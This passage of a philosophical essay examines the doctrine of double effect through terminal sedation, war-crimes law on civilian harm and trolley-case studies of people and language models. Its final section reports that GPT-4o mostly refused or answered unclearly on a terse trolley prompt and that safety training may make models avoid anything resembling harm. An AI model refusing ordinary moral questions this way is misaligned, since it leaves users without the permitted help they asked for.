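None of this evidence comes from randomised trials, because it would be unethical to assign patients in agony to go without sedation. The comparisons could mislead in either direction. Doctors sedate the patients with the worst symptoms, who may already have been closer to death, which would make sedation look more dangerous than it is. But patients also have to live long enough to be sedated, which could make it look safer than it is. Surges and colleagues report that clinical trials and prospective studies, which follow patients forward from the start, are still lacking. The findings also mostly concern patients in their last days or weeks whose doctors adjusted the dose carefully, so they don't show that a careless dose is harmless.

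If the foreseen death usually doesn't happen, pain relief at the end of life is a poor illustration of double effect, though it is the most popular one. People readily accept that a doctor may relieve pain even if doing so hastens death, and courts have relied on that acceptance, but in the typical case there may be no hastened death to excuse. The doctrine is still relevant, because intention depends on what the doctor believes. A doctor who wrongly expects the next dose to kill, and gives it only for the pain, is still accepting a death as a side effect. If she gives it in order to kill, she acts wrongly according to the doctrine, even if the dose only relieves the patient's pain.

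*The Double Effect of Pain Medication* argues that the false belief in the double effect of painkillers also leads to undertreated pain. A doctor who fears hastening death may withhold morphine that would have been safe.

The evidence also makes the doctrine stricter on doctors whose treatment does kill. The doctrine requires them to minimize harmful side effects. McIntyre points out that as techniques improve, a reason that once justified hastening a death may no longer do so, because the doctor could have controlled the pain without hastening death. She finds it shocking that some people read the doctrine as permission to stop worrying about a dying patient's life. On that reading, a doctor could stop monitoring vital signs or raise doses carelessly. But patients who accept some risk for comfort may still greatly value the time they have left.

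### Sedation without fluids

The survival studies offer little reassurance when doctors keep a patient who might live for months deeply sedated and give her no food or fluids. She will die of dehydration if her disease does not kill her first. The doctors in *Vacco v. Quill* called this practice "terminal sedation" and described it as inducing a barbiturate coma and then starving the person to death. They said New York's rules let doctors bring about death while keeping "plausible deniability".

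The U.S. Supreme Court accepted New York's answer that such sedation rests on informed consent and double effect. McIntyre criticizes this answer. On the Court's view, a doctor who sedates a patient may hasten death but does not intend to. When she withholds fluids, she may intend to let the patient die, but the disease causes the death. Each claim is plausible alone, but together they are used to justify a case in which the patient may die of dehydration in a coma that the doctor induced.

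Quill, Dresser and Brock (1997) argued in *The rule of double effect* that the doctrine does not permit sedating patients at the end of life while withholding life-prolonging treatment. They said that the sedation relieves suffering, but that doctors withhold the treatment in order to hasten death, so the death is intended. They took this as an objection to the doctrine, not to the sedation, which they noted was generally acceptable in law and medical ethics.

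A defender of double effect can answer that the doctor withholds fluids because the patient refused them. A patient may refuse fluids for any reason, and a doctor can respect the refusal without acting for the same reason. The European guidance supports this answer by making hydration a separate decision from sedation. If the patient had accepted fluids, the doctor would still have sedated her and would have achieved everything the doctor wanted.

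The answer works for that doctor, but not for one who raises the subject of withholding fluids himself because he doesn't want his patient to lie unconscious for three months. He can't be withholding them for her comfort, because she is unconscious and fluids would not make her suffer. If nobody means to wake her, the coma can be shorter only if she dies sooner. Bennett's bomber could at least imagine his victims getting up again after the surrender, but the patient's recovery is no part of this doctor's plan. Even if he says that he intends only to avoid a long and pointless coma, it seems right to say that he intends her to die sooner, and Quill and colleagues are right about him.

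Doctors may not always reason in this way. Near death, they may have other grounds for withholding fluids, for instance that a drip no longer benefits the patient. These grounds are fewer when death is further away, which is why many people want continuous deep sedation limited to patients with a short life expectancy. Surges and colleagues set no such limit. They hold that this sedation should generally be used only in the final stages of life, but their panel could not agree on a precise definition of those stages.

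Juth, Lindblad and colleagues (2010), in *European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) framework for palliative sedation*, criticized the earlier European guidance for not doing enough to show how sedation differs from "slow euthanasia", partly because it overlooked an ambiguity in the concept of intention. Giebel (2016), in *End-of-Life Options and Double Effect*, places the burden of proof on anyone who uses the doctrine to defend terminal sedation to show that neither the coma nor the death is the intended means to the good effect, and she thinks they usually fail. The coma is plainly a means, since the patient stops suffering because she is unconscious. That counts against sedation only if it is wrong to aim at unconsciousness. Catholic teaching allows this for a serious reason, so the remaining question is whether the death is also an intended means.

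Since 2016, French law has given some patients with a serious and incurable illness a right to continuous deep sedation until death, combined with painkillers and an end to life-sustaining treatment, which the law defines to include artificial food and fluids. The right covers patients who are expected to die soon and whose suffering does not respond to treatment. It also covers a patient who decides to stop a treatment, if stopping it will bring death soon and is likely to cause unbearable suffering. A person who could have lived for a long time on a ventilator can therefore qualify by refusing it.

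The requirement that death be near makes most French cases different from the one that troubles Quill and colleagues, because a patient with only hours or days to live will usually die of the disease before dehydration can kill her. The requirement makes less difference when a patient gives up the ventilator, although her doctors can say that they sedate her only to spare her the suffocation. In May 2025, the National Assembly voted for a separate bill to allow assisted dying. Under such a law, a patient who wanted to die could ask for it directly, and the doctor would not have to describe the death as a side effect.

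### Redescribing everything

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress think, in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, that the doctrine lets people foresee "almost anything as a side effect". Noia calls this the redescription problem and shows that it affects the doctrine's other conditions too. When a doctor gives a fatal dose of morphine, we can describe the act as injecting a drug or as killing a patient. We can attribute a sedated patient's death to her cancer or to lack of water. Even proportionality depends on how we describe the suffering and how near we judge death to be. Someone who already approves of the sedation could therefore describe the case so that it meets all four conditions.

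Beauchamp and Childress prefer to say that people intend everything they specifically will in accordance with a plan, including effects they merely tolerate. This stops the redescription. But a doctor who gave a dying man morphine believing it would shorten his life by a day would then intend the man's death as much as Cox intended his patient's, and double effect could no longer distinguish the two cases.

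Noia correctly replies that applying the doctrine means determining whether a doctor intends the death, not assuming that she doesn't, so if clinicians often intend their patients' deaths, as the bioethicists Franklin Miller and Robert Truog claim, this counts against those clinicians and not against the doctrine. Noia also argues that applying any moral principle takes judgement, and that Catholics have other help with this, such as Church teaching and spiritual direction. But she accepts that Catholics who have all this help still disagree about how to describe an act, so the problem remains.

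McIntyre sets a firmer limit on what people may redescribe as a side effect. A dentist looking for a bad tooth probes and asks the patient to tell her when it hurts. The pain is her means of finding the tooth, although we would naturally say that she doesn't intend to hurt anyone, because she regrets the pain and wouldn't press again if she had found the tooth some other way. If regret were enough to make the pain a side effect, a terror bomber who was sorry about his victims could claim the same excuse, and the doctrine would permit the raid it was supposed to forbid. Many doctors who say that they intend only to relieve suffering are giving their reason for acting and may be leaving out the means.

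This rules out the crudest redescriptions, which omit a step that the plan depends on, but not the harder ones, in which the plan depends only on something closely connected to the death. A surgeon performing a craniotomy can say that he needs a smaller skull, and a doctor sedating a dying patient can say that she needs the patient unconscious. The doctor's claim is more believable because unconscious patients can go on living. Anyone who doubts her can ask whether she offered fluids.

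Beauchamp and Childress point out that double effect cannot settle whether an earlier death harms a patient in this condition. Noia agrees, but replies that the doctrine was never meant to, since it concerns right conduct and relies on a wider morality to determine which effects are bad. The doctrine restricts only harms, so a doctor who thinks that death would not harm her patient has no harm to redescribe. Her disagreement with a Catholic colleague is about the value of the patient's remaining life, and no account of intention would resolve it.

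According to Noia, Quill argues that clinicians' intentions are often partial and contradictory, and that the rule of double effect, by condemning any wish for the patient's death, encourages clinicians to hide such wishes from others and from themselves. Faris and colleagues (2021) suspect that double effect has become so closely tied to sedation because the medical community is uncomfortable with the moral and political complexities of end-of-life decisions.

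McIntyre would drop the prohibition in rare cases. If only sedation can relieve a patient's intense suffering, and the patient has refused life-sustaining treatment and asked for help to die sooner, the doctor could openly provide sedation in a way that hastens death. People who consider the prohibition absolute cannot accept this, and those who can must still decide whether to offer the same help to someone who is depressed or too proud to depend on others. McIntyre leaves that question to public debate.

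## Civilian deaths in the law of armed conflict

A commander who shells a town can say, like a doctor who sedates a dying patient, that he expected deaths but did not aim at them. The law of armed conflict partly accepts this distinction. It allows an attack on a military target even if the attacker knows that civilians will die, but it limits the civilian harm he may expect to cause and requires him to try to reduce it.

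The main rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States is not, though it accepts versions of many of its rules.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The rule of *distinction* forbids attacks directed at civilians. Crimes of War's *Art 51* reproduces the wording that civilians "shall not be the object of attack". Article 52 of the Protocol gives the same protection to civilian objects, meaning any that are not military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A school is normally a civilian object, but it can become a military objective if an army puts its headquarters there.

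Article 51's rule against attacking civilians depends on whom or what the attacker means to hit, not on whether he wants anyone to die. Bennett's bomber needs civilians only to seem dead, but he still bombs them deliberately and so violates the rule. Article 51 also prohibits violence, or threats of violence, whose "primary purpose" is to spread terror among civilians. The bomber violates this rule too, because he makes people seem dead in order to terrify the rest.

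An attacker can also violate Article 51 without aiming at civilians, because the article prohibits *indiscriminate* attacks, such as firing into a town without aiming at any particular military target.

The rule of *proportionality in attack* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The word "incidental" means that the rule applies even if the attacker doesn't aim at the harm. Because the rule depends on expected results, an attack that unexpectedly kills a hundred people may be lawful, while one that happens to kill nobody may be unlawful.

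The legal rule of proportionality is close to the fourth condition of double effect, except that military advantage is the only good that counts under the rule. A soldier fighting for an aggressor can therefore meet the legal test as easily as one defending his own country.

Article 57 also requires precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. They must call off an attack if they find that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive, and must warn civilians if circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. A commander with no bad intention can break these rules even when the harm he expects is proportionate. For example, even if a bridge is important enough to justify killing the people crossing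 it at noon, he may not bomb it then if he could just as easily destroy it at night, when it is empty.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians or civilian objects. It is also a war crime to launch an attack knowing it will cause incidental harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage. This is harder to prove than a violation of the Protocol, which does not require the excess to be clear or the attacker to know the harm will happen. The Statute has no separate crime of failing to take precautions, so a careless commander may violate the Protocol without committing a crime that the ICC can try.

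Article 30 of the Statute generally treats a person as intending a result that he knows will happen "in the ordinary course of events", much as English murder law treats virtual certainty. But the law still has to separate what an attacker aims at from what he expects to hit, because knowing that civilians will die can't be enough to make an attack one directed *at* civilians. If it were, everyone who bombed a barracks knowing that the blast would kill a passer-by would be guilty of attacking civilians, and there would be no need for a separate crime of causing excessive harm.

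### The strikes on Ukraine's power grid

From October 2022 until at least March 2023, Russian missiles struck power plants and substations across Ukraine. In March 2024, ICC judges issued arrest warrants for two commanders, Lieutenant General Sergei Kobylash of Russia's long-range aviation and Admiral Viktor Sokolov of the Black Sea Fleet. In June, they issued two more, for Sergei Shoigu, who had been defence minister during the strikes, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff.

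All four are accused of directing attacks at civilian objects, causing excessive incidental harm, and committing inhumane acts as a crime against humanity. According to the ICC's *Situation in Ukraine* (2024), the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were directed at civilian objects. For any installations that "may have qualified as military objectives", they found that the expected civilian harm would have been clearly excessive. Khan, the ICC's prosecutor, had argued the case in the same way, according to his *Statement by Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC*. The warrants' contents are secret, so the public does not know which installations he meant.

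Moscow has insisted that it targets only military facilities, The Courier reported. Suppose one of the four came to trial and said that his forces hit a substation because it powered a railway carrying ammunition. He says he aimed only to stop the trains, though he foresaw that a hospital and thousands of flats would lose power too. If the judges believed him and agreed that the substation was a military objective, they would have to acquit him of directing that strike at a civilian object.

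They could still convict him of causing excessive harm, even if they accept everything he says about his aim. That charge depends on what harm he knew the strike would cause to civilians and what military advantage he expected from it. By admitting that he foresaw the blackout, he has helped the prosecution prove what he knew. He could not defend himself by saying that the harm was incidental, since the crime consists in causing incidental harm. As in the case of the bomb on the aircraft, the judges would not have to decide how close the harm was to the defendant's plan.

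He could also define the military advantage more broadly, claiming that each strike contributed to a campaign that weakened Russia's opponents along the whole front. The Statute's word "overall" gives him some room to do so. He could say that he did not know how bad the blackout would be, or argue about which harms count. UNN's *Prosecutor General Kravchenko sent materials to the ICC regarding Russian attacks* reports Ukraine's figures for a later series of strikes, between July 2025 and February 2026, which killed 11 civilians and injured 68, while almost every resident of the country felt the consequences. If judges counted only the people whom the missiles hit, a fairly modest military advantage might outweigh the harm.

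The prosecution's case is much stronger if judges also count people who fall ill or die because they have no heat, water or medical equipment. It seems right to count them when the attacker foresaw these effects, since freezing to death is as serious a harm as being killed by the blast. But the Statute refers to deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, not hardship in general, so prosecutors would have to show that the attacker knew the cold would injure people, not just make them miserable.

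On the charge of a crime against humanity, the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the suspects intentionally caused great suffering through a campaign against a civilian population, carried out under a state policy. Under Article 30, it may be enough that they knew the suffering would follow. But the prosecution must also prove that the campaign was directed against civilians, so a defendant who persuaded the judges that every site was a genuine military target could contest this charge too.

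No trial has begun. The ICC's *Sergei Ivanovich Kobylash* still listed him as at large in November 2026, and the court cannot hold a trial without the accused. h.ua's *Україна закликала виконати всі ордери МКС щодо російських посадовників* (2026) reports that earlier that month the Ukrainian diplomat Andriy Melnyk called on the court's member states to carry out all six of its public warrants for Russian officials. Two of the six are for President Vladimir Putin and Maria Lvova-Belova, over the deportation of Ukrainian children. RFE/RL's *Ukraine's Long, Cold Wait For Justice As Russia Strikes Energy Targets* noted in January that the court had not charged Putin over the power grid, though it may have warrants it has not made public. In February, Ukraine sent the court its material on the more recent strikes, hoping that prosecutors would widen the charges.

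The court's future is also uncertain. On 9 October 2026, the United States imposed sanctions that will prohibit transactions with the court after six months, as Sukhov (2026) reports in *US sanctions court that seeks to arrest Putin, prompts backlash*. The ICC has never convicted anyone of causing excessive incidental harm. The warrants show that a prosecutor can use this charge against a defendant who redescribes his target, but judges have so far accepted it only on the fairly low standard of proof for an arrest warrant.

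### How tribunals infer what an attacker was aiming at

Judges must decide what a defendant was aiming at before they can convict him of attacking civilians. Commanders seldom put an intention to attack civilians in writing, so tribunals usually infer this from the weapon, the accuracy of the fire and the pattern of attacks.

Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994. In 2003, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted him of crimes that included violence meant to spread terror among civilians. The judges examined individual cases of sniping and shelling, considering how far each victim was from the front line, whether soldiers were fighting nearby, and whether the victim could have looked like a soldier. A bullet that hits a civilian beside a trench may well be a mistake, but it is much harder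 to believe that almost two years of fire on people at funerals, on trams and in their gardens was one.

In one incident in June 1993, two shells landed among about 200 people at a football tournament in a car park, killing more than ten. A significant number of soldiers were there, so Galić's defence could claim that the target was military. Most of the judges held that the attack was unlawful either way. If the gunners had fired into a residential area without checking what was there, the attack was indiscriminate. If they had aimed at the soldiers, the expected harm to a crowd with many children in it was clearly excessive. The warrants over Ukraine's power grid, issued twenty years after this judgment, rest on much the same reasoning.

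The judges also said that an apparently disproportionate attack can be evidence that civilians were the real target. This is reasonable because someone who accepts enormous civilian harm for a trivial military gain may have wanted the harm. But he may also not care, and a gunner who doesn't care can fire the same shells as one who wants people dead. The judges in Galić's case reduced this problem by holding that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. In 2006, the appeal judges increased his sentence from twenty years to life.

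The same tribunal had more difficulty with the case of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general whose artillery shelled four towns in August 1995, during an offensive to retake territory from Serb rebels. The towns contained both civilians and military targets. In 2011, the trial judges sentenced him to 24 years in prison, relying heavily on where the shells had landed. They decided that any shell landing within 200 metres of a legitimate target had been fired at it. According to the ICRC's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, the judges treated every impact further away as evidence of an unlawful attack.

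The International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* explains the inference. If the guns were accurate to within 200 metres, a shell that landed further than that from any military target could not have been aimed at one. The argument depends on a reliable figure for accuracy and a complete list of military targets. A shell that landed 300 metres from the nearest barracks might have been aimed at a passing army lorry. The trial judges ruled this out because they found that Croatian forces had no way of identifying moving targets in the towns.

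On appeal, all five judges rejected the 200-metre standard. According to the ICTY's *Judgement Summary*, the trial judgment contained no indication that any evidence suggested such a margin. Three of the judges acquitted Gotovina and his co-defendant, the police commander Mladen Markač, in November 2012. Carmel Agius and Fausto Pocar dissented, objecting that the majority had examined the trial judges' reasons one at a time and ignored the evidence as a whole, which included an order from Gotovina to put the towns under artillery fire.

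The appeal judges were surely right that a court can't send someone to prison based on an invented margin of error. How widely shells scatter depends on the gun, the range, the weather and other factors. But the dissenters also had a point, since we can reasonably suspect that a shell landing a kilometre from any military target wasn't aimed at one, whether the proper margin is 200 metres or 400.

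The case also implies that the less accurate a weapon is, the more easily its user can explain a civilian's death as a miss. The rules on precautions and indiscriminate attacks partly address this problem, since firing a very inaccurate weapon into a town can be unlawful whatever the target. But failing to take precautions is not a crime under the Rome Statute, so a prosecutor may still need to prove what the attacker was aiming at.

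Russian missiles have repeatedly hit Ukrainian power stations, probably deliberately, so the dispute is mostly about why Russia chose these targets. In October 2026, a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian authorities had intentionally attacked civilian objects. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's assault on Ukraine's energy grid is a war crime, UN says*, the commission found that commanders knew the heating plants they hit in large cities were indispensable to civilians, particularly in winter. Interfax-Ukraine's *UN Commission of Inquiry* adds that Russian authorities had officially declared they would continue the attacks and had referred to plans for doing so. The commission inferred that it was state policy to deprive civilians of energy and make them suffer.

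The commanders' knowledge is weak evidence of their aim, because anyone who destroys a city's power station for a military reason also knows that people will be cold. The choice of heating plants is better evidence, since they are much less likely than a substation to supply a railway or an arms factory. Official statements could be better still, depending on whether they announced attacks on energy or on civilians. The commission also interviewed 255 people who had lived through the previous winter, but their testimony can only establish how much they suffered, not what the commanders wanted.

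### Soldiers who accept risk

The philosopher Michael Walzer thought that soldiers must do more than avoid aiming at civilians. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he added a second requirement to double effect, that soldiers also intend to reduce the harm they foresee and accept risk to themselves to do so. Lee (2004), who calls this "double intention", agrees that the original doctrine lets soldiers put civilians at too much risk.

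One of Walzer's examples comes from the memoir of a British soldier in the First World War. He and his comrades were clearing cellars in a French village and could have thrown in their grenades without looking first. Because civilians might be hiding there, they shouted a warning first, which gave any German soldiers below a chance to shoot before they did. At one cellar, they shouted twice, heard nothing, and were about to pull the pins when a young woman called out. She was sheltering there with her family, who had been too frightened to answer.

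If the soldiers had thrown the grenades without shouting, they could have said truthfully that they were aiming only at Germans. Under Walzer's requirement, that answer is not enough. Like the guidelines on sedation, the requirement also gives other people something to check, since they can hear whether a soldier shouts.

It is much harder to say how much risk soldiers have to accept. According to McMahan, the dominant view among just war theorists is that soldiers must accept a greater risk to themselves, up to a point, rather than impose a smaller one on civilians as a side effect. These theorists disagree about where that point lies, and others reject the requirement altogether. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin argued that a state should put the safety of its own soldiers before that of civilians who are neither its citizens nor under its control. Walzer and Avishai Margalit replied in 2009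 that soldiers should take as much care around the enemy's civilians as they would around their own. Luban's *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011) defends a version of Walzer's conclusion on somewhat different grounds.

The Protocol requires "feasible" precautions, but lawyers disagree about whether a precaution is feasible if it would put soldiers in more danger. Walzer's requirement adds less when the attacker is far away. A crew that launches a missile from hundreds of kilometres away often has no extra risk to accept, so the only way to protect civilians may be to choose another target or not to fire.

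### Whose description counts

Some critics think these rules mainly protect attackers. In 1994, the lawyers Chris af Jochnick and Roger Normand argued that the laws of war had done more to help wartime violence than to restrain it, because states had written them to give priority to military necessity. Their case study was the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition crippled Iraq's electricity supply, and water and sewage treatment failed along with it. The coalition could describe the power stations as military targets and the lack of clean water as incidental.

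The charge of causing excessive harm is supposed to meet this objection, since it doesn't depend on how the attacker describes his aim. But it does depend on how he describes the military advantage, which he may be able to exaggerate, and there is no agreed way to compare that advantage with civilian deaths. Judges also have to consider what he knew when he attacked, and much of that information comes from him and his own side.

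Much also depends on what counts as a military objective. Common Dreams' *As 'Freezing Winter' Looms, Amnesty Slams Russian Attacks on Ukraine's Energy Infrastructure* reports Amnesty International's strict view that electricity and heating installations are civilian objects except while they meet the legal definition of a military objective. RFE/RL quotes a group of international lawyers who in November 2025 defended Ukraine's strikes on Russian oil facilities, arguing that the facilities generate revenue for Russia's war machine and that Ukraine tries to limit the effect on civilians. The second point is relevant to proportionality and precautions, but the first is more contentious. The United States accepts that an industry can be a military objective because it sustains a war effort, but many other states and lawyers reject this. If paying for a war were enough, an attacker could describe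 most of an enemy's export industries as military targets. A better argument for the Ukrainian strikes is that the refineries also supply fuel to the army.

In *War, Innocence, and the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Lichtenberg attributes a different justification for protecting civilians to the philosopher George Mavrodes. He thought the distinction between soldiers and civilians reflects no intrinsic moral difference, but that there will be less carnage in the long run if armies fight only a limited class of people. On this view, we should judge a rule about targets by how many lives it saves, and it could be worth keeping even if some attackers use it to excuse their actions. The same reasoning would favour rules that outsiders can check, such as a ban on attacking heating plants in winter, over rules that depend on what a commander intended.

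## Trolley cases put to people and to language models

Philosophers who write about closeness rely heavily on their own reactions to imaginary cases and usually reject a criterion that conflicts with those reactions. Psychologists have asked thousands of other people about similar cases, and researchers have since put them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Switch, footbridge and loop

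The best-known cases involve a runaway trolley. Foot introduced the first in 1967, and Thomson and others later varied it. In *switch*, the trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In *footbridge*, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. In *loop*, the side track leads back to the main one, so turning the trolley saves the five only if it hits a man standing on the side track.

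Double effect can explain why someone would accept turning the trolley in the switch case but not pushing the man in the footbridge case. The five would be just as safe if the side track were empty, whereas the man on the bridge saves them by being hit. But pushing him also requires physical contact and creates a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one. The loop case removes these two differences, since the agent only throws a switch but needs the trolley to hit someone.

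The loop case does not separate an intention to kill from an intention to use the man's body. The agent needs his body to stop the trolley but would be glad if he survived, so on the strict view his death is a side effect. People who object to turning the trolley may think the agent intends the man's death, or they may think, like Quinn, that using him in this way is bad enough even if his death is not intended.

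### What people judge permissible

*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) reports how about 5,000 visitors to a website judged trolley cases between September 2003 and January 2004. The visitors came from 120 countries, but most were from English-speaking ones. Of those who saw the switch case first, 89 per cent thought it permissible to turn the train, while 11 per cent of those who saw the footbridge case first thought it permissible to push the man.

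The loop case also has two versions. In one, Ned can turn the train onto a side track, where a heavy man will slow it down and give five people on the main track time to escape. In the other, Oscar can turn the train onto a side track where a heavy object will slow it down, but a man is standing in front of the object. Both Ned and Oscar throw a switch, and the same number of people live and die, but only Ned needs the train to hit the man.

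Of those who saw Ned's case first, 56 per cent said he could throw the switch, compared with 72 per cent for Oscar. This is good evidence that the difference between a means and a side effect matters to people, but it matters much less than the footbridge case suggests. The gap is 16 percentage points, compared with 78 between the switch and footbridge cases, which also differ in physical contact and in whether the agent creates a new threat. Since a majority allowed Ned to use the man, the results fit the weaker version of double effect better than an absolute ban, at least if people think he intends the man's death.

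The effect nearly disappeared when people judged both cases in one session, with only 5.8 per cent giving different answers. Hauser and colleagues think that seeing similar stories together led people to answer them alike. Catholics were no more likely to judge the cases differently (5.6 per cent) than people with no religion (7.2 per cent), although Catholic theologians developed the doctrine.

To find more people who judged the two cases differently, the researchers wrote to some who had seen only one case and had either condemned Ned or excused Oscar. About 20 weeks after the first case, on average, 207 of them judged the other one, and a third allowed Oscar's action but forbade Ned's. This doesn't show how common the pattern is, because the researchers had chosen people whose first answer already fitted it. They asked the people who showed the pattern to explain their answers. After setting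 aside responses that were blank or added assumptions to the story, they had 23 explanations, of which only three pointed to a real difference between the cases.

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, found that people generally justified their judgements by saying that acting is worse than omitting, or that physical contact makes harm worse. They generally did not say that harm is worse as a means than as a side effect. If people follow this principle without being able to state it, they probably can't tell us what criterion of closeness they use either.

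The contrast between switch and footbridge appears in newer data too, though the gap is smaller. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 65 per cent of participants judged the sacrifice appropriate in switch and 27 per cent in footbridge, with no significant difference between younger and older adults.

### The chairman who didn't care

In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park what a character in a story had done intentionally. In the story, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment, and the programme goes ahead and harms it. Another group read the same story, except that the programme helped the environment.

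The chairman has the same plan in both stories, and he expects its effect on the environment without aiming at it. Yet *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that 82 per cent of people said he intentionally harmed the environment in one story, and only 23 per cent said he intentionally helped it in the other. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs well-known experiments to run on AI systems, gives the sample as 78 people, half for each story. It also describes a second experiment, with 42 people, about a lieutenant and his soldiers, in which 77 per cent called the harmful side effect intentional and 30 per cent called the helpful one intentional.

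This result threatens any test of closeness that relies on intuition. Double effect is supposed to explain why some acts are wrong by showing that the agent intends a harm. If people call a harm intentional partly because they disapprove of it, they may feel that the potholers intend to kill because they have already condemned them. Pruss noticed the same tendency when he looked for counterexamples to double effect. The problem is most serious for Chappell, who relies on a community's shared understanding of what people are doing, and for Delaney, who leaves hard cases to judgement. It is less serious for the strict view, on which only the agent's plan matters.

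A defender could reply that doing something intentionally is not the same as intending it. People may say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally because he did it knowingly and without reluctance, while agreeing that the harm was not part of his plan. This is a fair reply for philosophers who distinguish the two, but it doesn't help Anscombe much, because her account is about what people do intentionally. Although she denied that her indifferent man at the pump poisons the household intentionally, most of the people in the park would probably have said that he does.

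The psychologists Uttich and Lombrozo, as summarised in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, suggest instead that people respond to whether someone has broken a norm, moral or not, and that moral disapproval is only one instance of this. That would make the judgements less of a prejudice, but they would still be unsuitable for testing closeness. We need to know whether the agent intended the harm before we can decide whether he broke the rule against intended harm, so our answer can't depend on whether he broke a rule.

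### Means and side effects in language models

The nearest language-model counterpart to the pair of loop cases is an experiment by Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*. They had GPT-4 write short dilemmas from a template that varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened without the agent, and whether it came from an act or an omission. Eighty people first rated the harms and benefits, and their ratings did not differ credibly between the means and side-effect versions. Then 100 people and two models, GPT-4 and Claude-2.1, judged ten scenarios involving mild harms.

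When the harm was a means, people rated the action slightly less permissible, by 0.09 (95 per cent interval 0.03 to 0.16), and the harm more intended, by 0.19. Both models' ratings differed in the same directions, although when asked about intention, the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating. Both models are now several generations old.

People's ratings of intention depended more on whether the harm would have happened anyway (an effect of 0.33) than on whether it was a means. This is odd if intention depends on the agent's plan, which may be the same whether or not the harm would have happened anyway. Like Knobe's result, this suggests people's answers about intention partly reflect how much they blame the agent.

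The wording of the scenarios is also a problem. In one, an architect renovates a park, which temporarily deprives residents of it and disappoints them. The means version includes the phrase "as a means to", so a model could respond to the phrase without working out the architect's plan. The plan also requires only that the park be closed, so on the strict view the residents' disappointment is a side effect in both versions. Classifying it as a means assumes that it is close enough to the closure to count as one. GPT-4 could not reliably separate means from side effects when it wrote both versions together, so the researchers had it write them separately.

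Several later studies use switch and footbridge, which differ in more than whether the death is a means or a side effect. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) put both cases to four OpenAI models. Two of them, o3 and o3-mini, reason at length before answering. He was following up a 2025 study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, which had asked, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich also tried reversing the order of "Yes" and "No", describing the case in full, and asking whether the action was morally permissible. He collected 100 answers to each wording. The table gives the percentage that favoured sacrificing one person to save five, for three of the four wordings.

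| Model | Switch, original | Switch, described | Switch, "permissible" | Footbridge, original | Footbridge, described | Footbridge, "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o's low figure in the original switch case is an effect of wording. Most of its answers there were refusals or unclear, and with a full description it always chose to pull the lever. Its answers about footbridge did not change in the same way, so it seems to respond to something in the case itself. GPT-4o-mini is less consistent. On the switch case it said "Yes" even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No", so its answers about footbridge should be treated with caution. It almost never said that the user should push the man but usually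 said that pushing him was permissible. These answers are compatible, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do.

A model that consistently answers the switch and footbridge cases differently isn't necessarily distinguishing means from side effects. *CORDA* (2026) gave models a fixed order of moral rules. They followed it more readily in a switch case than in a transplant case, where obeying required more direct harm. The paper suggests that safety training may teach models to avoid anything that resembles harm, which can look like following a principle. Such a model would refuse to push the man whether or not his body was needed to stop the trolley.

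Models sometimes give the traditional reason. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compares five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected that pushing the stranger uses him as a mere means. This is weak evidence about how the model reached its verdict, since the footbridge case and its standard explanation are common in the training data of such models. A model may be able to give the explanation and still be unable to distinguish Ned's case from Oscar's, which people can do even when they can't say why the cases differ.

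Some models also show Knobe's effect, and training seems to strengthen it. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compared versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma before and after *finetuning*, further training that adapts a model to a use. Before finetuning, the models rated good and bad side effects as about equally intentional. Afterwards, all three rated bad side effects as more intentional, relative to good ones, than they had before. People in the same study gave average ratings of 7.62 for bad side effects and 4.47 for good ones. An older model, GPT-3.5, hardly varied its answers about the chairman. According to *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), it assigned "a lot of blame" for the harm in every run and "a lot of praise" for the help in 516 runs (99.2 per cent). We therefore can't use a language model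 as a neutral judge of closeness, because its judgements of what is intentional may depend on its training and on whether the result is bad.

### Sensitivity to wording alone

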